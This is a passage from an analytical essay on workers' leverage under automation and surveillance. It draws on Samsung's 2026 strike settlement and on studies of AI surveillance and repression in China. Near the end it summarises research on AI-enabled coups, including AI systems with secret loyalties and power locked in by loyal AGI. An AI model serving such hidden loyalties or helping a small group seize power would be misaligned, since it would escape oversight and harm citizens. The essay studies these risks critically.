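South Korean law requires some work to continue during a strike to prevent damage to facilities and materials. The court ordered normal staffing for fire protection, exhaust and drainage systems, and ordered the unions not to disrupt work that prevents damage to equipment or deterioration of wafers. According to *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks* (송, 2026), this work included loading new wafers and managing their flow through the fab. Loading new wafers looks more like production than damage prevention, so this took away much of the work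 the union could withhold. The court also barred the union from occupying facilities or blocking entrances.

The court had required usual staffing on "weekdays or weekends and holidays." Samsung wanted 7,000 people on duty, but the union argued that the order allowed the smaller weekend crew. Lawyers quoted in The Financial News' *Although Samsung Electronics Won the Ruling, the Fire Still Smolders* (2026) mostly sided with the company, and one thought the ruling effectively banned the strike. Samsung, however, reportedly believed that the order wouldn't prevent disruption if more than 30,000 people walked out.

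Each union faced a fine of 100 million won (about $70,000) for every day it broke the order. The union claimed that a day of the strike would cost Samsung over 1 trillion won, 10,000 times the fine, so the fine was a weak deterrent. The unions had more to fear from being held responsible for an accident. A former judge said the union would be held responsible for one if it had supplied 6,900 workers when the company had asked for 7,000.

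For maintainers, the order is the most discouraging part of the case. Workers whose absence would ruin equipment or wafers can do the most damage by striking, and the court kept them at work to prevent that damage. A maintenance crew that struck alone could lawfully have withheld almost nothing except repairs that could safely wait. Courts can also widen such orders. In October 2026, a court raised the number of processes that must keep running during disputes at Samsung Biologics, the group's drug-making company, from three to nine (Kim, 2026, *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*).

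### A deal with hours to spare

The government had strong reason to prevent the strike because Samsung accounts for nearly a quarter of South Korea's exports. The prime minister said he would consider emergency arbitration, which bans industrial action for 30 days while a state commission works on a settlement. President Lee Jae Myung, a former rights lawyer whose government is seen as union-friendly, wrote that management's rights deserved as much respect as labor's, according to Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026).

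On the night of May 19 the union accepted a proposal from the commission, but Samsung refused it. The next day the labor minister joined the negotiations himself, which is highly unusual in a dispute at a single company. The two sides reached a deal hours before more than 45,000 workers were due to walk out.

Samsung agreed to put 10.5 percent of its chip business's operating profit into a special bonus pool for chip employees, with no cap on payments. It will pay the bonus in shares until 2035, but only if the chip division meets annual profit targets. Kommersant's *Профсоюз Samsung проголосовал за соглашение с менеджментом* gives these as 200 trillion won until 2028 and 100 trillion won after that. Wages also rose by an average of 6.2 percent.

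The new special bonus pool is 10.5 percent of profit. JURIST's figure of 11.5 to 12 percent probably also includes the regular annual bonus, which Samsung kept, along with its cap of half a year's salary. In an example from The Korea Herald's *Samsung's strike-averting wage deal passes union vote*, a memory employee earning 100 million won a year gets about 550 million from the special pool and about 600 million in all. If the regular bonus raises everyone's total in the same proportion, the two bonuses together come to 10.5 × 600/550, or about 11.5 percent of profit. Including less profitable chip units would raise that slightly, because their staff get smaller special bonuses and the regular bonus makes up more of their total.

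Union members ratified the deal on May 27, with 73.7 percent of 62,616 voters in favor. Support was 80.6 percent in the largest union, which is dominated by chip workers, but only 21.1 percent in the second union, according to EFE's *Sindicatos de Samsung aprueban el acuerdo salarial evitando una huelga histórica*.

### What the threat was worth

Estimates of what the strike would have cost varied widely. The union estimated more than 30 trillion won over the 18 days, while JPMorgan's analyst expected just over 4 trillion won in lost revenue (Fortune, 2026). The analyst's figure is about 220 billion won ($150 million) a day, not far from the $100 million daily loss (D) in the running example. Observers cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) thought even a 5 percent slowdown in memory production would reduce quarterly revenue by less than 1 trillion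 won. They considered a full shutdown very unlikely because it would require close coordination across sites, shifts and jobs.

The bonus pool could cost up to 31.5 trillion won in 2026 alone if chips account for nearly all of the forecast 300 trillion won profit. That is nearly eight times the revenue JPMorgan expected Samsung to lose in a strike. So either Samsung feared a much larger loss than JPMorgan expected, or it had other reasons to pay.

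It probably had both. After an 18-day strike, fabs might have needed another two to three weeks to return to normal. Samsung's chip executives reportedly told the union that some customers might refuse chips shipped during a strike because they couldn't be sure of the quality. Customers who moved to SK Hynix or the American company Micron would have been hard to win back, since approving a new supplier's chips is slow and expensive.

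Samsung also had to compete with SK Hynix for staff. The final figure of 10.5 percent is only half a point above both SK Hynix's 10 percent and the 10 percent Samsung had reportedly proposed. Compared with that proposal, the strike threat seems to have won workers little extra money but a much longer commitment, because Samsung had resisted making uncapped bonuses a fixed part of its pay system. Some of the gain therefore came from skilled workers' ability to take jobs elsewhere, which doesn't depend on the power to stop a fab.

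The memory shortage made each lost chip more valuable, but it also meant that higher prices could have offset Samsung's lost output. If output had fallen by 5 percent and memory prices had risen by more than 5.3 percent as a result, Samsung's memory revenue would have gone up. The main losers could have been its customers and the businesses waiting for those customers' products. This may partly explain why the government intervened so forcefully. Workers in an industry with spare capacity could not count on the same attention.

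The law also helped the workers, who could recruit openly, announce a strike weeks ahead and take part legally. The dispute therefore provides almost no evidence about whether monitoring could have stopped them from organizing. The political setting was fairly favorable too, since the government chose to mediate when it could have tried to ban the strike for 30 days. Public sympathy is harder to judge. The size of the bonuses set off a national argument about wealth, and one labor advocate contrasted them with the growing number of workers who have no job security.

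The dispute is good evidence that high automation does not by itself eliminate workers' leverage. It gives little indication of how much leverage remains, because nobody can separate the effect of the threat to production from the effects of competition for staff and the government's desire for a settlement. It also didn't test whether AI guidance makes workers easy to replace. TrendForce cites a Korean report that it would have been difficult to find substitutes for so many strikers, and nothing suggests that Samsung had novices ready to take over with AI guidance.

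### A union divided by its own success

The deal split the workforce. The special bonus went only to the chip division, and some chip workers stood to receive 100 times as much as colleagues who make smartphones. By June 4 about 18,000 people had left the largest union, which lost its majority status, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Two rival unions each passed 20,000 members.

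One of them, Donghaeng, mainly represents staff outside the chip business. It had left the joint bargaining group because it felt the talks ignored them. Its membership jumped from about 2,600 to 13,000 in a single day around the time of the deal, but the largest union didn't let it vote (The Korea Herald, *Nonchip union seeks injunction against Samsung wage vote*). On June 23 the Suwon court rejected Donghaeng's request to suspend the agreement (권, 2026, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*). In August Donghaeng filed an unfair representation complaint with a regional labor commission. If the commission upholds it, the two sides may have to reopen the deal (강, 2026, *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*).

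Chip workers were divided as well. Foundry workers had caused the largest fall in output in April, but memory workers got the largest bonuses because the payments followed profit. Bonus estimates for the chip division ranged from 210 million to 600 million won per person. By September the largest union was trying to win over foundry and chip-design staff to regain its majority (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback*). In November other employees applied to set up a sixth and a seventh union at the company. The seventh's leader had been a branch head in the largest union, according to *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진* (류, 2026).

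This probably lowers the chance (p) that the whole workforce will act together again, but it may matter less for a strike limited to the fabs. The day after the vote, the largest union said it would bargain separately for the chip and consumer divisions in future (김, 2026, *삼성 초기업노조 "DS·DX 투트랙 교섭 체계로"…최승호 위원장 재신임 묻는다*). A smaller union of chip workers would still include the people best able to stop production, and they would share the gains with fewer colleagues. Maintainers who bargained alone could share the gains among even fewer people, but the court order would restrict them more than any other group.

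### Automation plans that came first

On June 16, three weeks after the vote, Samsung opened a data-sharing platform to more than 60 equipment suppliers. Samsung had kept even error codes inside the fab for security reasons, so a technician had to come in when a machine broke down. Suppliers can now see the data in real time and diagnose faults remotely. The replaceability argument relies on this kind of remote diagnosis, although someone still has to make the repair.

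Samsung has also converted some lines to run without people in packaging, the stage where finished chips get their protective casing and connections. It claims that production staff on those lines fell by about 85 percent and equipment breakdowns by nearly 90 percent. The figures cover only part of its packaging operation and none of its wafer fabs. If they are accurate, the fall in breakdowns could matter more to maintenance workers than the job cuts, because they would have fewer repairs to withhold in a dispute.

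Samsung wants unmanned fabs by 2030 and says its aims are efficiency, quality and safety. Clubic calls it tempting to conclude that the company is automating to take away the union's main source of leverage, the strike. The timing mostly supports Samsung's explanation, because the company has talked about factories without people since 2023. On February 28, 2026, nearly two months before the April rally, it presented a plan to convert all its manufacturing sites into AI-driven factories by 2030, according to Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026). TSMC, SK Hynix and Intel have similar targets.

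The dispute might still have sped up automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employers have more reason to automate jobs that pay a premium, and the new bonuses are a very large one. But the bonus pool is a fixed share of profit, which weakens this incentive. If Samsung cuts a job, it saves the worker's salary, but the worker's share of the pool goes to colleagues. Unless Samsung renegotiates the deal, it can't recover that money by employing fewer people before 2035.

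Samsung's robot program for the fabs also began before the strike threat. Its chip division created a permanent team on September 1, 2026, from a task force formed in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The union was already growing quickly by then, so this date is weaker evidence than the plans of 2023. On November 26, 이 reported that a robotics team in the division would choose outside partners by the end of the year, test the technology in 2027 and start using robots in fabs in 2028. That would leave only two years to reach the 2030 target, and Samsung hasn't published results showing that its robots can do the work.

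Equipment maintenance will probably be the first job the robots take on. Since 2024, Lam Research has sold a robot that installs, fastens and cleans replaceable parts, and the Korean press expects Samsung to build something similar. The work is still at an early stage. Parts and maintenance steps differ from one machine to the next, so Samsung has to standardize the procedures before a robot can follow them. Other people could also follow those procedures with AI guidance, which might let Samsung replace some technicians well before the robots are ready.

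## Whether evidence from companies carries over to an authoritarian state

Samsung's unions could legally organize workers and threaten a strike, but an authoritarian government could have banned the unions and jailed their leaders. Most of the evidence on AI guidance and workplace monitoring also comes from employers bound by labor law, who can dismiss a troublesome technician but can't arrest him or forbid him to leave the country. When the employer is a regime, all three terms of the leverage formula change, though not always in the regime's favor.

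### Phones, cameras and prison

A company mostly sees what workers do on its premises and computers. A state can also draw on phone records, bank transfers, travel and street cameras. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how Chinese officials can use big data to anticipate protests and act before they happen.

The extra data could prevent many of the false alarms. In the earlier example, a second check that made unrelated mistakes cut the wrong flags from 200 to four. A company may struggle to find such an independent check, but a state already has several sources of data. A third check of the same quality would leave about 15 of the 20 organizers flagged, and probably nobody else. In practice the mistakes would overlap somewhat, because a sociable technician who works odd hours may look suspicious in every database.

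A state can also punish people more severely. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, where dismissal is the only punishment, the job has to be worth at least e/q more to a worker than unemployment. If a state adds a punishment that costs him F, the condition becomes:

q(J − U + F) ≥ e

The job then needs to be worth only e/q − F more than unemployment. If e is 1 and q is 0.5, a firm with F at 0 has to offer a premium worth 2. A regime with F at 2 or more doesn't have to offer any premium.

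CIVICUS Monitor, which rates civic freedom around the world, reports that China detains people arbitrarily and for long periods and quickly represses protests. When workers at Jasic Technology, a welding-equipment maker in Shenzhen, tried to form a union in 2018, the company fired several of them, and police later detained workers and their student supporters. The national security law and new union rules are "hollowing out" Hong Kong's unions, according to a labor-rights report summarized in CounterVortex's *East Asia Theater*.

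A technician in prison can't fix the machines, so a regime that needs 180 days to replace him has the same reason to hesitate before arresting him as a company has before firing him. But the regime can try to make him work in prison. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed a bomber in custody with other imprisoned engineers. His case is evidence that rare expertise doesn't always protect the people who have it.

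### Two studies of surveillance in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that AI helps a state suppress unrest. It matches 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies had awarded about 28,000 of the contracts to facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases from these companies rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

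It was harder to establish whether the technology worked, because the places with the most unrest bought the most of it. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using variation in the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder, rain and visibility affect whether people in a given place protest too. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather should have produced in each prefecture, then checked whether it produced less unrest where the police already had more AI.

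One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and AI combined with more high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. This is fairly good evidence that the police systems themselves mattered. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval in the main estimate for AI without cameras runs from almost no reduction to about half.

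If maintainers responded like the protesters in this study, the chance of starting (p) would fall from 0.5 to between 0.25 and 0.375, a much smaller drop than to the 0.1 in the running example. But facial recognition is most useful for identifying strangers in a crowd, and an employer already knows its technicians' names. The comparison could also understate what a regime can do, because a regime can watch 2,000 maintainers much more closely than a city of several million, and the data end before language models could read workers' messages in bulk.

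The second study, Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), examines how a ruler responds to better information. It starts from the problem Kuran described, that people under a dictatorship hide their opinions. A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep the whole population fairly content, for instance by spending on welfare. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

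Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police system of population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance that China later extended to street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu compared changes in spending and arrests over the same period between counties that had the system and counties that did not yet have it. Local governments with the system spent more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods, and they held more political prisoners. The results held when Xu controlled for earlier conditions and matched similar counties, in case counties that expected trouble had built the system sooner.

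If Xu's finding extends to maintainers, surveillance reduces both their chance of acting and what they can win. A regime that knows who the organizers are can arrest them instead of raising everyone's pay. However, Xu's theory does not cover countries that live on income such as oil money, because they can afford to buy the loyalty of particular groups. A regime whose income came from automated factories might resemble these countries, and the few people who kept the factories running would be an obvious group to pay.

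Even if a ruler paid workers off, he could withdraw the reward once the danger had passed, as Xu points out. Unlike Samsung's staff, the workers would have no independent court to enforce a ten-year bonus scheme. So the same threat to production may gain workers less in a dictatorship, even if it would harm the ruler as much as it would a company.

Surveillance may also become less effective over time. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that digital surveillance makes people in China more compliant in everyday matters, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking the rules.

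### Protests that continue anyway

Chinese workers still protest often. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026), which draws largely on social media, lists 846 protests of all kinds between April and June 2026. Workers led 24 percent of them, or about 200. Protests over unpaid wages were 60 percent more frequent in the four months before the Lunar New Year of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, according to Freedom House (2026). Tibetan Review, relaying an analysis for Sky News, puts the total for 2025 at more than 5,000.

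The 846 protests are 45 percent fewer than in the same quarter of 2025, but this fall is poor evidence that surveillance has stopped people from protesting. In February 2026 regulators ordered social media platforms to remove posts that incited "negative feelings," and Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If the monitor missed half the protests it would otherwise have found, the comparable figure for 2026 would be about 1,690, slightly more than the roughly 1,540 a year before. Many protests generate several posts, so it probably missed fewer than half.

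These protests show that workers can still start collective action in a heavily monitored country, but they are a poor guide to what maintainers would do. A well-paid fab technician has much more to lose by being fired than a worker whose employer has stopped paying him. A complaint against a bankrupt builder also threatens the regime much less than a stoppage at a data center that the police use. And the protest monitor can't count the actions that surveillance prevented.

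Workers in China sometimes win money by protesting. In November 2022, new recruits at Foxconn's iPhone factory in Zhengzhou clashed with police over promised bonuses, and Foxconn offered them 10,000 yuan each (about $1,400) to resign and leave. The recruits had leverage despite the police, but Foxconn used the payment to get rid of them. It could do this only because assembly workers are fairly easy to replace.

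### Orders, exit bans and reserves

A regime can shorten the replacement time (T) in ways that no company can. It can move technicians from other plants by decree and train soldiers as a reserve. It can also stop experts from going abroad or taking other jobs, which limits how long they can hold out. In the earlier example with 40 indispensable experts, leverage reached $8.5 billion only because they stayed away for two years. If they ran out of money after 60 days and returned to work, their leverage would be 0.5 × ($100 million × 30 + $20 million × 30), or $1.8 billion.

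No published study seems to measure how much these powers shorten a stoppage at a fab or data center. One historical comparison is the 1981 US air-traffic controllers' strike, when the government dismissed more than 11,000 strikers and kept a reduced schedule flying with supervisors, controllers who hadn't joined the strike and military staff. Rebuilding the workforce took years. A state with reserve staff could therefore restore some of the work within days but go without the rest for a long time.

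Iran's oil workers did much better against a dictatorship. They went on strike in the autumn of 1978, and production fell from nearly six million barrels a day to less than two million. Output partly recovered after the Shah installed a military government and sent soldiers to the oil fields. The workers walked out again in December, and exports stopped. The Shah left the country the following month.

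The Iranian strike is good evidence that workers at a critical point can hurt a ruler who has soldiers and a feared secret police. But the strikers were part of a national uprising, and the soldiers had no AI guidance on how to run an oil field. A maintenance crew that stopped work on its own would be in a much weaker position.

### What a stoppage costs a ruler

A company cares about lost output because it loses the revenue. A ruler may care less if the loss falls mostly on citizens. In spring 2022, Chinese authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months to stop the spread of Covid, at great cost to the economy. But they let the city's big chip makers keep running, with staff living on site.

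A ruler also has something at stake that a company doesn't. He depends on data centers, power and communications to watch people and send out the police. His daily loss (D) could be written as:

D = cL + rV

Here L is the value of the output lost each day, and c is the share of it he cares about. V is what staying in power is worth to him, and r is how much each day of the stoppage adds to his chance of losing power. Suppose c is 0.2, L is $100 million and V is $1 trillion. If the stoppage doesn't threaten his rule, D is $20 million. If each day adds 0.01 percentage points to his chance of losing power, D rises to $120 million. These numbers are only illustrative, but maintainers may gain more by being able to interrupt the systems that enforce his rule than by halting ordinary production.

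Workers would find it difficult to cause such an interruption if the ruler had planned for it. If 0.1 percent of the servers in a data center failed each day and nobody replaced them, about 16 percent would be out of action after 180 days. A regime that needed 5 percent of the servers for surveillance could shut down entertainment and shopping services first. A single failure in power or cooling, however, can disable the whole site. A ruler would probably assign his most trusted crews to those systems and keep a duplicate site.

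### Whether rulers still need many people

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, since soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can deliberately lose paperwork. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check, because a small group would no longer have to persuade soldiers, officials and analysts if AI systems could do their work. Its main concerns are AI systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

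Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take the idea further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They point out that an institution today can delegate work only to people, whose goals often differ from its own. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems could do everything the institution needs to survive. Developers could test those systems in simulated crises and might be able to read their reasoning. If such an institution already dominated the world militarily and economically, it could run enough loyal systems to far outnumber its human opponents and watch anyone who might threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues think this could keep a regime's values in place for millions of years.

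Both arguments are conjecture about technology that doesn't exist yet. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely, and it assumes developers learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a related outcome, in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk.

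Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. This matters for maintainers because, taken literally, it includes replacing a pump, so they would already have lost their leverage. Their argument barely covers the years in which AI can plan, analyze and monitor but people still have to make the repairs.

During those years, a ruler would depend on fewer people, and maintainers would make up a larger share of them. That would not necessarily give maintainers the power that soldiers and officials once had, because a small group is cheaper to buy off, as in the example of the 40 experts. Paying 20,000 maintainers an extra $1 million a year each would cost $20 billion, a large sum, but one a major state could afford. Citizens who had relied on soldiers and officials to restrain the ruler would gain nothing from these payments.

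The little evidence there is on how AI affects the need for staff comes from police forces. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that more of their new recruits went into desk jobs rather than patrols. Fewer officers may be in a position to refuse an order in the street, but the department depends more on the people who run its systems.

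### Frightened workers, watchers and foreign suppliers

Severe punishment can backfire if workers respond by hiding their mistakes. Suppose admitting a mistake costs a technician two months' pay, while hiding one costs him ten months' pay if his superiors find out. He is better off admitting it if he thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20 percent. A regime that treats every mistake as sabotage makes the two punishments equal, so he is better off hiding the mistake unless he is certain to be caught.

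The evidence for this comes mainly from ordinary workplaces. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found more reported drug errors where nurses rated their managers better. She concluded that nurses there were more willing to report errors. The Soviet Union provides a political example, though it concerns secrecy among senior officials. After an accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant in 1975, they didn't share its lessons with operators of similar reactors, including those at Chernobyl.

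Hidden faults reduce the ruler's output, but they don't give workers leverage, because workers can't bargain over faults they won't admit to. AI that monitors the equipment would also make mistakes harder to hide. So technicians' fear is a better reason to doubt that a regime's plants would run well than to think the technicians could win concessions.

The people who run the monitoring could have more bargaining power. They decide which warnings reach the ruler, who may not know what they left out. Crozier and Friedberg counted control over information among the main sources of power in organizations. Traditional surveillance also needed many such people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million. According to AsiaNews (2026), an official in China's Shaanxi province admitted that the people sent to watch and block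 petitioners now outnumber the petitioners.

This evidence shows that surveillance can take a lot of labor, but not that the people doing it have used their position to win anything. A ruler can also have two surveillance teams check each other, or give the work to AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI would have to trust it, because he couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If so, he might only replace his dependence on human staff with dependence on a system he can't check, though this is also conjecture.

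Foreign suppliers are a better-documented constraint. Huang and Tsai (2022), in *Securing Authoritarian Capitalism in the Digital Age*, argue that autocracies have to buy surveillance technology abroad or let private companies into a strategic industry. China built its own private companies. By 2019, according to Global Policy's *China's Role in Global Digital Repression*, Chinese firms had exported surveillance technology to at least 63 countries. A regime that buys monitoring technology abroad may need the seller for updates and repairs, though it could switch sellers if the terms became too harsh.

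Chip equipment is harder to replace because a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies dominate the market. In October 2022 the US government restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and Lam Research and KLA, another American equipment maker, withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese producer of memory chips. Beijing couldn't order those engineers back to work, but Yangtze Memory kept producing chips with its own staff and turned increasingly to Chinese equipment. Its own technicians may have become more valuable to the company once the foreign engineers had gone.
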